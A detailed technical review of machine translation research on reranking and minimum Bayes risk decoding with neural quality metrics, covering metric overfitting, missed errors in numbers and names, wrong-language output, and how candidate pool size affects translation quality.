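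The German differences are small, and the paper slightly overstates one result. It lists tuned reranking followed by MBR decoding as one of the two systems with the highest MQM scores in both languages, but the German score it reports for that system is 95.44, just below beam search. Tuned reranking alone was the only system that beat beam search in German.

The two human studies also found different sizes for some effects. Tuned reranking improved the Russian MQM score by more than six points but the 1-to-5 rating by only 0.03. Human ratings can be unreliable measures of how much better one system is, even when they agree on which is better.

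*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* marks significance only for improvements, which is a more serious limitation. We can't tell directly whether the drops under fixed reranking were larger than chance would produce. For English–Russian, a rise of 0.10 in the rating was significant, which suggests that the drop of 0.37 was too. The English–French drop of 0.29 also looks large next to a significant rise of 0.13. These comparisons aren't a proper test, because ratings of the reranked translations may vary more. The English–German drops of 0.09 and 0.01 could easily be noise. The Russian MQM drop of 3.53 points, taken alone, could easily be noise too, because MBR decoding's rise of 3.87 was not significant.

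The case against reranking with COMET-QE alone is strong, at least for the versions that existed then. Two kinds of human evaluation in this study support it, and so does Google's separate test, which used other raters and another translation model.

In the paper's main results, the BLEURT and chrF columns for the small models appear to be swapped, since the BLEURT scores are around 56 and the chrF scores are below 1. The COMET scores and human ratings are unaffected.

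### Why several signals may be safer than one

Fixed and tuned reranking chose from the same pools, and both used COMET-QE. Tuned reranking added three more QE metrics and the model's log-probability, and used human references to set the weights. Any of these differences could have protected it from overfitting.

A simple model shows how extra metrics can help. Suppose that a metric's score for a candidate is its true quality plus an error:

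q = t + e

Suppose also that t and e are independent and vary across the pool roughly as normal distributions, with variances σ²ₜ and σ²ₑ. If a candidate's score is x points above the average, the part of x that we should expect to be error is

x · σ²ₑ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead is error. Now suppose we average K metrics with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two metrics' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is

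σ²ₑ · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

If the errors of four metrics have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the metrics reduces the error variance to 62.5% of its original size, and the share of the winner's lead that is error falls from 50% to 38%. If the correlation is 1, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all. The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably well above zero because the metrics were trained in such similar ways.

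Real errors are also less regular than this. The worst cases are probably candidates that one metric overrates by a wide margin. Fixed reranking always chooses such a candidate if the margin is large enough, but in tuned reranking the other metrics' scores can outweigh the error.

The log-probability doesn't come from human ratings, so it is less likely to share the metrics' mistakes. Fitting the weights may have helped too, since it could reduce the weight of a QE metric whose choices compared badly with human translations. This was necessary for some of the metrics. For the large English–German model, reranking with only the QE metric OpenKiwi lowered the COMET score from 0.5795 to 0.5623, while the tuned combination raised it to 0.6276.

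The human study didn't test reranking without the log-probability or with untuned weights, so it can't show whether the log-probability or the tuning helped. But in all four settings, people preferred the translations from tuned reranking to those from fixed reranking, and these translations also scored higher on COMET, so a higher COMET score isn't harmful in itself.

Later work gives some support for combining metrics. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) simulated selection with various metrics on translations that people had already rated. Combinations generally agreed better with the human scores than single metrics did. The paper acknowledges that the simulation was imperfect, because MBR decoding or QE reranking had already selected the rated translations.

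### Later human evaluations

WMT 2022 added a less flattering comparison. The organisers of its metrics task wanted unusual translations to test metrics on, so they ran MBR decoding with three utility metrics on 256 plain samples per sentence. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, report the MQM scores, with lower being better:

| Utility metric | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
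|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| COMET | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| BLEURT | 1.11 | not tested | 2.51 |

BLEU was the better choice for two of the three language pairs, even though the same report argues that people should stop using it as an evaluation metric. This result makes the advantage of neural utility metrics look less secure than it did in Google's first study. The evaluation didn't include beam search output from the same translation model, so it doesn't show whether any of the three improved on ordinary decoding. The evaluation also included the tuned reranker, which did worse than all the MBR systems in German and Russian. That isn't a fair comparison of reranking with MBR, because the reranker used older translation models from 2019.

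The results with epsilon sampling a year later were more clearly positive. For Freitag and colleagues' 2023 study, professional translators compared beam search with MBR decoding over 1,024 samples, using BLEURT as the utility metric. MBR decoding did better in all four language pairs, whichever sampling method supplied the candidates. Epsilon sampling at a temperature of 1 gave the best results:

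| Language pair | Beam search: BLEURT / MQM | Temperature 1: BLEURT / MQM | Temperature 2: BLEURT / MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 74.4 / 1.36 | 78.6 / 1.04 | 79.6 / 1.26 |
| English–Chinese | 61.9 / 4.77 | 67.2 / 3.61 | 68.9 / 4.40 |
| German–English | 74.5 / 1.43 | 76.1 / 1.07 | 76.4 / 1.25 |
| Chinese–English | 65.8 / 3.61 | 70.2 / 3.02 | 70.1 / 3.38 |

Raising the temperature to 2 increased the BLEURT score for three of the four pairs, but the MQM score got worse for all four. The researchers call this "reward over-fitting". Of the six MBR versions for English–German, the one with the lowest BLEURT score had the best MQM score, and the one with the highest BLEURT score had the worst. So BLEURT was useful for choosing among candidates, but misleading when the researchers used it to decide how to generate them. A developer who relied on it for both would have picked a temperature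 of 2 and lost most of the improvement for English–Chinese.

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, found that a single QE metric can also choose well, although COMET-QE had failed to. They used MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference, to rerank 1,024 epsilon samples for each English–German sentence. The MQM penalty fell from 1.81 to 1.50, a significant improvement. MetricX-QE is newer than COMET-QE and has two billion parameters, and epsilon sampling had kept the most improbable tokens out of the pool, so it's hard to say which change explains the better result.

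Their main proposal was to build the quality judgment into the translation model. They used MetricX-QE to sort the training examples by quality into ten labeled groups of equal size. In one version they added the label to the source sentence, so they could request the highest quality when translating. This needed no pool and reduced the penalty to 1.43. MBR decoding with BLEURT on 50 candidates from the same model reduced it further, to 1.36.

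In the other version, the model predicted the quality label of its own translation, and the researchers used these predictions to rerank 1,024 samples. COMET rose significantly, from 85.8 to 86.5, but the MQM penalty also rose, from 1.81 to 2.07. On a separate set of translations, the model's predictions correlated less well with human scores for single segments (0.412) than those of MetricX-QE, the metric it had learned from (0.626). Tomani and colleagues point out that COMET and MetricX-QE were trained on the same WMT data, so COMET may share some of the biases that affected the choice of translations.

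### How much a higher COMET score meant

Comparing each of the four selection rules with beam search on each of the four models in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* gives a rough check on COMET. The COMET score rose in all 16 comparisons, while the human rating rose in 11 and fell in five. Four of the five drops came from fixed reranking, and the fifth, under MBR decoding, was negligible.

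COMET was somewhat informative, since it scored fixed reranking below the other three rules for every model. But the differences were sometimes far too small. For English–Russian, fixed reranking scored 0.6207 on COMET and MBR decoding 0.6242, while their human ratings were 3.25 and 3.66. The size of the COMET gain over beam search didn't reliably show whether the translations had improved either. Fixed reranking gained 0.085 for English–Russian and made the translations considerably worse, while tuned reranking gained only 0.048 for large-model English–German and made them, if anything, slightly better.

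Meanwhile, Amrhein and Sennrich were using MBR decoding with the same version of COMET to look for the metric's weaknesses, which include low sensitivity to errors in numbers and names.

By 2023 it was well established that choosing translations with a metric could produce output that people preferred to beam search output, sometimes by a wide margin. It could also make translations worse. When developers used COMET or a closely related metric to choose, they couldn't tell from a higher COMET score whether the translations had improved, so they needed human ratings. Some of the human ratings from 2024 were less favorable than the earlier ones.

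## Which translation errors do the metrics fail to see?

How often reranking selects translations with a given error depends on how the metric scores that error. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates give the wrong year. If the metric penalises wrong years heavily, reranking will almost never select one of those ten. If the year doesn't affect the score, reranking will select one about 10% of the time. If the metric rewards an error, that error will be more common among the selected translations than among the candidates.

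This is why Amrhein and Sennrich could use MBR decoding to test COMET for weaknesses.

### Wrong numbers and names

They trained translation models for German to English and English to German on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 100 plain samples and used them both as candidates and as pseudo-references. The utility metrics were two versions of COMET (one trained on direct assessments, the other on MQM scores), BLEU, and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts shared words.

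Some of the translations chosen with COMET had the wrong numbers or names, even though most of the samples had the right ones. In one case, the German source says that someone called Green left a band in 1970. The translation chosen with chrF++ kept the year, but the one chosen with COMET changed it to 1980. In another, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". MBR decoding can only reject such outliers if the utility metric gives them lower scores for differing from the other samples.

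To check this on the whole test set, the researchers computed F1 scores. For numbers, F1 combines the share of numbers in the translation that also appear in the source with the share of the source's numbers that the translation keeps. For the names of people, they compared the translation with a human reference instead. Higher is better:

| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
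|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with COMET (direct assessment) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

Even the human translation scores below 100 because the matching is crude and counts "15:00", for example, as an error for "3 pm". The researchers therefore checked the number mismatches by hand. About 3% of numbers were wrongly flagged, whichever metric was used to choose the translation. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the direct assessment version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

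Beam search did best on numbers, but BLEU and chrF++ are fairer baselines for COMET because all three were used to choose from the same samples. Those samples probably contained more wrong numbers than beam search output. Translations chosen with the direct assessment version of COMET had more than one and a half times as many wrong numbers as those chosen with BLEU or chrF++, and those chosen with the MQM version had more than three times as many.

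It's surprising that the MQM version did worse, because MQM annotators mark individual errors. In a further experiment, the researchers used each metric to pick the sample closest to two human references instead of comparing the samples with each other. The MQM version's German–English F1 for numbers rose from 82.35 to 91.35, while the direct assessment version's rose only from 90.34 to 90.83. So most of the MQM version's extra errors seem to come from using machine translations as references, which it wasn't trained to do. The direct assessment version missed wrong numbers even with human references.

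### How much a wrong digit lowers the score

COMET did better in an earlier test by the organisers of the WMT 2021 metrics task. Given correct translations and copies with a swapped number, it mostly preferred the correct ones. But as Amrhein and Sennrich point out, a real candidate pool seldom contains both a perfect translation and a copy of it with a single flaw. Candidates differ in many ways at once, so their ranking depends on how heavily the metric penalises a wrong number compared with other faults.

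They measured this by making one small change to a human translation and recording how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. The change was to add, delete or replace one digit of a number, or to swap the whole number for another. They did the same with the letters of names and ordinary nouns. These are the average changes in score for the direct assessment version of COMET, including results from two follow-up experiments described below:

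| Version of COMET and what it compared the translation with | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 samples | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |
| Original, two human references | −0.068 | −0.123 | −0.360 |
| Retrained, 100 samples | −0.393 | −0.343 | −0.337 |

In the first row, changing a noun lowers the score about six times as much as changing a number. The comparison is a little unfair, because an extra letter turns a noun into a misspelling, while an extra digit just makes another number. Swapping whole words avoids this problem and gives a similar result: averaged over the two directions, the score fell by 0.05 for numbers, 0.11 for names and 0.33 for nouns.

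These penalties are also small compared with the normal variation in scores between good translations. Two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore easily get a higher COMET score than a correct one just because of its wording.

The poor quality of the samples used as pseudo-references does not fully explain why COMET overlooked the numbers, though their other differences may have masked the changes. The researchers repeated the test with two human references instead of the samples and altered the beam search output. Every kind of change now lowered the score more, but changes to numbers still lowered it least. BLEU, by contrast, penalised changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns.

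### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers

Another possible explanation is that COMET had seen too few wrong numbers in training. Amrhein and Sennrich took human-rated translations between German and English, altered a number or name in each, and lowered its rating by a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 of these synthetic examples to the 640,000 original ones. They tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the standardised rating scale.

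With the largest penalty, the retrained model lowered its scores for altered numbers and names about as much as for altered nouns, on average. It still lowered them less when a single digit had been replaced, as in the 1970 example. Its agreement with human rankings of systems hardly changed, so the retraining did little harm by that measure. But this also means that such agreement, the usual evidence for a metric, is weak evidence that the metric detects wrong numbers.

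The effect on the chosen translations was smaller. F1 for numbers rose from 90.34 to 92.65 for German–English and from 89.14 to 90.17 for English–German. Retrained COMET did not match the better of the two lexical metrics in any of the four tests in the first table. Adding more synthetic data didn't help, and large amounts lowered the metric's agreement with human raters.

The researchers suggest that the problem comes from XLM-RoBERTa, the pretrained language model inside COMET. It may represent different numbers, and different rare words such as names, with very similar vectors, which later training on human ratings can't easily separate. COMET compares averaged vectors, so if "1970" and "1980" have nearly the same vector, there is little difference for it to detect. Averaging alone can't explain the problem, because it dilutes nouns as well. The researchers didn't test this explanation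 directly, and they also leave open the possibility that human raters let wrong numbers pass in the original training data.

The researchers tested one language pair and one family of metrics. They also noticed some reversed negations and nonsensical German compounds in translations selected with COMET, but didn't count these errors.

### Translations that are too short or too long

Lexical metrics have biases of their own, and the best known concerns length. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, studied statistical systems whose developers had tuned them to score well on BLEU and which produced translations that were too short. BLEU multiplies its score for matching word sequences, called precision, by a brevity penalty. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, and c is no larger than r, the penalty is

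BP = exp(1 − r/c)

BLEU was designed to score whole test sets. It often gives a single sentence a score of zero, because a translation scores zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. A common fix, called BLEU+1, adds one to the number of matches and to the total for each sequence length. In effect, this adds an extra matching word to the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length, so it penalizes short translations too little.

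If a translation has nine words and its reference has ten, the brevity penalty multiplies its precision score by 0.89. If the penalty also included the imaginary eleventh word in the reference, it would multiply the score by 0.80. Nakov and colleagues found that scoring sentences one at a time was a second cause of short translations. A sentence gains nothing by being longer than its own reference, even if the test set as a whole is too short. Tuning on BLEU for the whole test set produced translations of the right length.

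Reranking and MBR decoding also score sentences one at a time. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested what this does to length. They used lexical utility metrics and 100 samples per sentence, and counted the average number of tokens in the results:

| Translation | German–French | Azerbaijani–English |
|---|---|---|
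| Human reference | 20.19 | 15.54 |
| Single samples | 19.99 | 15.15 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 19.62 | 14.45 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 | 14.41 |
| MBR with chrF, weighted toward precision | 18.02 | 12.99 |
| MBR with chrF, weighted toward recall | 20.89 | 15.88 |

The translations chosen with BLEU are too short, though only slightly shorter than the beam search output. The effect of the metric on length is clearer with two versions of chrF, one emphasizing precision and the other recall. Precision is the share of the translation that matches the reference, so emphasizing it favors short translations, which contain less that could be wrong. Recall is the share of the reference that the translation covers, so emphasizing it favors long ones. For German–French, the precision version chose translations 11% shorter than the human references, and the recall version chose translations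 3% longer.

The translations were still too short when the researchers scored each pair of texts in both directions, with each text taking a turn as the reference, and took the harmonic mean. They also found that MBR decoding used common words too often and rare words too seldom, though less so than beam search. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it matches fewer of the others.

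The same study shows that selection can remove errors that the metric does penalise. The researchers corrupted the training data by replacing some translations with copies of the source sentence. When copies made up about 10% of the training examples, they made up around half of the beam search output but less than 10% of the MBR output. A copy shares few words with real translations, so even a simple lexical metric gives it a low score.

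### High scores for text that isn't a translation

Neural metrics can give high scores to text that has nothing to do with the source. Yan, Wang and colleagues found this in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) by training translation models on metric scores instead of using the scores to choose among candidate translations. In their method, minimum risk training, the model generates several translations of a sentence, the metric scores them against the reference, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Over thousands of steps, the model can drift toward text it would never have produced before.

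An English–German model trained on BLEURT came to output the same hotel review for more than a third of a test set of 3,003 sentences. It produced the review 689 times in one form and another 386 times with one letter capitalised differently. The review praises the location and staff in clumsy German and includes the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit". The model's BLEURT score had risen by 15%, while its BLEU score had fallen to zero.

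BLEURT compares a translation with a reference and never uses the source. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a" and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. By comparison, human translations in Google's English–German test averaged about 0.76 with one version of BLEURT.

This seems hard to reconcile with professional raters' preference for translations chosen with BLEURT. The likely explanation is that MBR decoding can only choose among translations the model has sampled, and a model translating a news story will hardly ever sample a hotel review. Minimum risk training, however, gradually changes the model until it does produce such text.

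Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which probably made such text easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data had a similar bias. The problem disappeared when they trained on the average of BLEURT and another metric, or mixed in ordinary training on human translations. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, also had a universal translation, the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

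Training on COMET caused no such collapse. Zouhar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model trained on COMET can produce universal translations, but the ones it reports are for BLEURT and BARTScore. Their own experiments do show that COMET is too generous to some invalid output, especially when it is in the wrong language. They scored one commercial system's translations of English text, first in the right language and then in others. For English to Ukrainian, COMET-22 gave these averages:

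| Text scored as a Ukrainian translation | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| The system's Ukrainian translation | 0.832 |
| The system's Russian translation | 0.807 |
| The system's Chinese translation | 0.540 |
| Unrelated Ukrainian sentences | 0.472 |
| Empty text | 0.329 |

A Russian translation loses only 0.025 in COMET-22 score, even though the metric has a Ukrainian reference to compare it with. Without a reference, a QE metric such as CometKiwi has no information about which language the user wants. This could matter a lot for reranking the output of multilingual models, which sometimes produce the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running language identification and giving a score of zero to anything in the wrong language.

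They also suggest giving empty translations a score of zero. For German to English, CometKiwi gave empty translations an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.794 for the commercial system's translations. For 8 of 550 sentences, the empty text scored higher than the system's translation. An empty candidate would rarely be chosen from a large pool, though, because it would have to outscore every other candidate.

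COMET also picks up patterns in its training data that have nothing to do with quality. WMT systems got better from year to year, so Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET on translations labeled with the year they came from. When they gave it the same test translations with different labels, the average score rose from 0.737 with the label 2019 to 0.749 with 2021.

Real translations don't carry such a label, and a bias that affects all candidates for a sentence equally can't change which one is chosen. But candidates differ in style, and if a style was typical of the better systems in the training data, COMET may score it higher even in a bad translation. Zouhar and colleagues describe MBR decoding as an automatic way to exploit such biases. They advise developers who use it to say so and to rely on several metrics that aren't closely correlated.

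### Do newer metrics still miss these errors?

More recent metrics are larger and their developers trained them on more kinds of data, but names are still a problem. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested metrics on translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They left each translation alone and damaged the reference. A good metric should then give the translation a lower score, because it no longer agrees with the reference. The table shows how often the score went up instead, for the largest versions of XCOMET and the 2024 edition of MetricX:

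| Change to the reference | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Names replaced with other names | 27% | 23% |
| Reference in another language | 12% | 14% |
| Negation added or removed | 7% | 4% |
| Neighboring sentence added | 3% | 0% |

Both metrics failed most often when the fewest names were swapped, XCOMET in 38% of cases and MetricX-24 in 30%. This is the more realistic case, because human references with a wrong name usually have only one. It also matters for MBR decoding, where pseudo-references and candidates may differ in a name and the metric's score has to reflect the difference.

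Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name, which is too strong, since XCOMET and MetricX-24 both lowered the score in most cases. Those figures could also be wrong. Swapping names raised chrF for 98% of the segments, by 43 points on average, although replacing a correct name in the reference should normally lower it. GPT-5.5, the language model used to make the swaps, may have changed more than the names. The results for other languages don't have this problem, because chrF fell there as expected.

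They also disagree somewhat with the explanation that the underlying language models can't tell names apart. When they gave a translation model the damaged reference, a swapped name barely affected its output. They take this as a sign that better training could solve the problem. But they tested Qwen3.5-27B, and XCOMET and MetricX-24 use other language models. The experiment doesn't show that those models contain the information needed to tell names apart.

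*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests metrics on translations with deliberately added errors. Experts in Classical Chinese listed errors that matter to scholars, and the researchers used them to make 1,031 pairs of translations that differ in a single error. In one pair a duke becomes a king, in another a crow becomes a pigeon, and in others the subject or object of a sentence is missing. The metrics tested include COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX-24 and a GPT model prompted to give a score.

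All the metrics distinguished a real translation from an unrelated one or a jumble of words, but all of them missed some smaller errors, including omissions. MetricX-24 did best overall. The test used Classical Chinese, which is very different from the modern news text most metrics were trained on, so they may do better on ordinary material. But the test pairs are easier to judge than a real pool of candidates in one respect, because the two translations in each pair differ only in the error.

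Neither study tests wrong numbers separately, so it isn't clear whether the newest metrics would detect the 1980 error. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) summarises earlier work by Avramidis and Macketanz on German and English, in which strong metrics still had trouble with names, dates and units of measurement.

Other errors only become visible over several sentences. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) counts how many people a translated text appears to mention. EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, two multilingual language models, scored high on a QE version of COMET, but their translations often made one person appear to be several. A reranker that scores each sentence separately cannot detect this.

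*Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares automatic scores with human judgments for Swedish–English and Italian–Romanian in both directions. The two mostly agreed, and language identification caught output in the wrong language. But the metrics were poor measures of paragraph coherence, formality and the relative importance of words. They also tended to score literal translations too high. If they also do this within a candidate pool, reranking will favor literal translations even when a freer one would be better.

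## Does a larger pool of candidates make the overfitting worse?

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent translation, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the metric overrates. The claim that larger pools make overfitting worse can mean two things. The weaker version is that the gap between the improvement in metric score and the real improvement in quality widens as the pool grows. The stronger version is that beyond some pool size, the chosen translations get worse. The weaker version follows from ordinary assumptions about metrics, while the stronger one depends on what kind of mistakes a metric makes.

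### A simple model of pool size

Suppose that within the pool for one sentence, metric scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. We can measure both in standard deviations from the pool's average. A candidate with a score of m then has an expected quality of r × m. QE reranking takes the highest of N scores, so

expected metric gain = E[max]

expected real gain = r × E[max]

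where E[max] is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. This is the earlier model of true quality plus error, rescaled. With r = 0.3, an invented but plausible value, it gives:

| Pool size | Metric gain | Real gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates roughly doubles the gap, so the first claim holds. But it also doubles the real gain, which stays at 30% of the metric gain throughout. Returns diminish quickly, since the first 10 candidates add 0.46 and the next 990 add only 0.51.

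This model never predicts a fall in quality. As long as r is above zero, a higher score means higher expected quality, however large the pool. For quality to fall, the metric's errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores.

Suppose one sampled translation in 1,000 is three standard deviations below average in quality, but the metric scores it above everything else. A pool of 10 contains such a sample 1% of the time, a pool of 100 about 10% of the time and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The expected real gain is now 0.43 with 10 candidates, 0.40 with 100 and −1.54 with 1,000. It peaks at a little over 0.5 with 30 to 40 candidates.

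These rare samples would barely affect the usual tests of a metric. If the metric scored them five standard deviations above average, its correlation with quality would fall only from 0.30 to 0.28, so a developer can't tell from the correlation alone whether a pool of 1,000 candidates is safe.

MBR decoding fits this pattern less well because a larger pool adds pseudo-references as well as candidates. An odd candidate has to resemble the other samples to win, and adding samples makes that comparison more reliable.

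### Early curves

None of the studies discussed here has human ratings at more than two pool sizes, so we have to judge the shape of the curve from automatic metrics. Metrics that the researchers didn't use to choose the translations are better evidence.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* plotted COMET and BLEU for English to German as the pool grew, up to 200 candidates for reranking and 100 for MBR decoding. Scores mostly rose with more candidates, especially for plain samples, which started low. With the large translation model, however, the lexical metrics got worse as the pool grew. Overfitting to COMET could explain this, but so could a harmless change in wording, as it did in Google's first study of BLEURT. The paper's human ratings can't show which explanation is right because they cover only one pool size for each selection rule.

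*RMBR* (2022) separated the two roles of candidates in MBR decoding, as possible outputs and as pseudo-references. It kept 30 beam search candidates for each German–English sentence and varied only how many of them, starting from the top of the list, served as pseudo-references. The BLEU score of the chosen translations rose until there were about 21 pseudo-references and then fell, whether the utility metric was COMET or BLEU. The suggested reason is that the candidates near the bottom of the list were poor but very similar to one another, so each scored well against the others once they were included as pseudo-references. At least when the output is evaluated with BLEU, the only evaluation metric in this experiment, more pseudo-references help only if they are reasonable translations.

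A method can also search through more translations than its number of candidates suggests. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine!*, tested QE-fusion, which combines parts of several candidates into a new translation. They drew 5 to 200 English–German candidates from a language model with 2.9 billion parameters. At every pool size, QE-fusion had a higher BLEURT score than reranking with CometKiwi or MBR decoding with COMET. With 5, 10 or 25 candidates, it matched a reranker that used the human reference. Five candidates can be combined in many more than five ways, which also gives QE-fusion more chances to find a translation the metric overrates. BLEURT scores alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

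### From one candidate to 1,024

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of pool sizes of any study that includes human evaluation, in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. "Test-time scaling" means spending more computation when a model is used instead of training a bigger one. They used Qwen2.5, a family of general-purpose language models, in five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each source text in seven language pairs from WMT 2024, they generated 1,024 candidates by nucleus sampling and simulated smaller pools by drawing from these. They used CometKiwi to choose the translation but not to evaluate the results.

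On six pairs of widely used languages, all the neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++ rose until there were around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. The English–Chinese results for the model with 7 billion parameters are typical. Remedy is another neural metric, and lower is better for MetricX:

| Candidates | BLEU | chrF++ | XCOMET | MetricX | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
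| 1 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 73.62 | 3.10 | 64.59 |
| 8 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 77.00 | 2.52 | 66.60 |
| 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 79.12 | 2.31 | 67.01 |

In the normal model, 8 candidates should deliver about 44% of the gain from 1,024. Here they delivered 61% of the gain on XCOMET, 73% on MetricX and 83% on Remedy. The gains level off sooner than the normal model predicts, perhaps because CometKiwi is less reliable at telling very high-scoring candidates apart. The translation model may also have a limit to how good its translations can get. CometKiwi's own scores would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

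Four bilingual annotators then rated English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size, using ESA scores from 0 to 100. They rated only the two extremes, a pool of one and a pool of 1,024:

| Model size (parameters) | 1 candidate | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 |
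| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 |

The human reference scored 73.49. These large improvements show that a pool of 1,024 isn't necessarily harmful, even when only a single QE metric is used to choose the translation. BLEU and chrF++ fell slightly beyond 32 candidates, but that doesn't mean the large pool made the translations worse than a single sample.

The comparison makes reranking look better than it would in practice, though, because the "one candidate" baseline is a single random sample at a temperature of 1, which is typically worse than ordinary beam search output. Some of the improvement, especially for the small models, may just come from avoiding bad samples. The ratings also seem quite noisy, since the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples scored below those of the 3-billion-parameter model.

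The more important limitation for our question is that nobody rated the pool sizes in between, so we can't tell from the ratings whether quality rose all the way to 1,024 or peaked at 32 and then fell slightly. Tan and colleagues planned to add ratings at other pool sizes.

They also conclude that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one. The smaller model had the higher average rating in seven of the ten possible pairings, by less than half a point in two of them. On several neural metrics, the 14-billion-parameter model choosing from only eight candidates roughly matched a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter model, with about a quarter of the memory.

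### English to Icelandic

The results differed for the seventh language pair, which involves Icelandic, a language Qwen2.5 handles poorly. For every model except the largest, BLEU and chrF++ dropped considerably as the pool grew. The neural metrics kept rising, including those that use a human reference.

Tan and colleagues show how the output for one randomly chosen sentence, about the oversight of jails, changed with the number of candidates. With one candidate, the output was mostly invented words that look like Icelandic, and its CometKiwi score was 0.30. With 256 candidates, the selected translation had a long passage of Chinese in the middle and scored 0.41. With 1,024, it was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

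This closely matches the example with one terrible sample in 1,000. A nearly complete Chinese translation was so rare that it turned up only in the largest pool, and then it won by a wide margin. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify which language the user wants, so it could score the Chinese text as a good translation of the English.

No one rated the Icelandic output, but Chinese is clearly the wrong answer. It's less clear how much was lost, because the first candidate was useless too. Fake Icelandic raises the chrF++ score somewhat because it shares characters with the reference, so the drop in chrF++ may exaggerate the harm in sentences like this one. The harm would be real where the smaller pool contained a rough but understandable translation. Language identification would filter out candidates in the wrong language, but not other kinds of rare, overrated candidates.

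Even with 1,024 candidates, the metric can only choose text that the model already produces now and then. Tan and colleagues compared this with training the model by reinforcement learning, using a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model translating English to Chinese, training led to an XCOMET score of 78.01, slightly below the 79.12 from choosing among 1,024 candidates, but a much lower BLEU score, 27.8 compared with 35.4. A gap of that size suggests that training moved the translations much further from their original wording, though the English–Japanese ratings show that a lower BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean worse translations.

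### Whole documents

*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) applied the method to whole documents and paragraphs, with pools of 1 to 32 candidates. It tested translation between English and Japanese in both directions, using one language model and two conventional translation systems. The source texts averaged 4.3 sentences. SLIDE performed best among the trained metrics. The version used here scores windows of seven sentences with CometKiwi and averages the results.

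Choosing between two candidates with SLIDE raised the BLEURT score by 2.00 points, and choosing among 32 raised it by 5.09. When a language model scored the candidates from 0 to 100 instead, the gains were 1.63 and 4.30. Scores were still rising at 32 candidates, but two candidates gave 39% of SLIDE's gain from 32, while the normal model predicts 27%. Returns therefore diminished faster than predicted, as they did in English–Chinese.

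With 32 candidates, SLIDE's gain shrank to 2.34 points for the longest texts, those with 512 to 1,024 source tokens. One reason is that CometKiwi and several of the other metrics can't process more than 512 tokens. But even with a perfect metric, reranking would probably produce a smaller gain on long texts. If a document has k sentences whose quality varies independently across candidates, the standard deviation of their average quality is 1/√k times that of a single sentence. For a four-sentence text, choosing among whole translations therefore gains half as much per sentence as choosing each sentence separately. A pool of 32 translations of a long document allows much less selection per sentence than a pool of 32 translations of each sentence, which limits both the benefit and the scope for overfitting.

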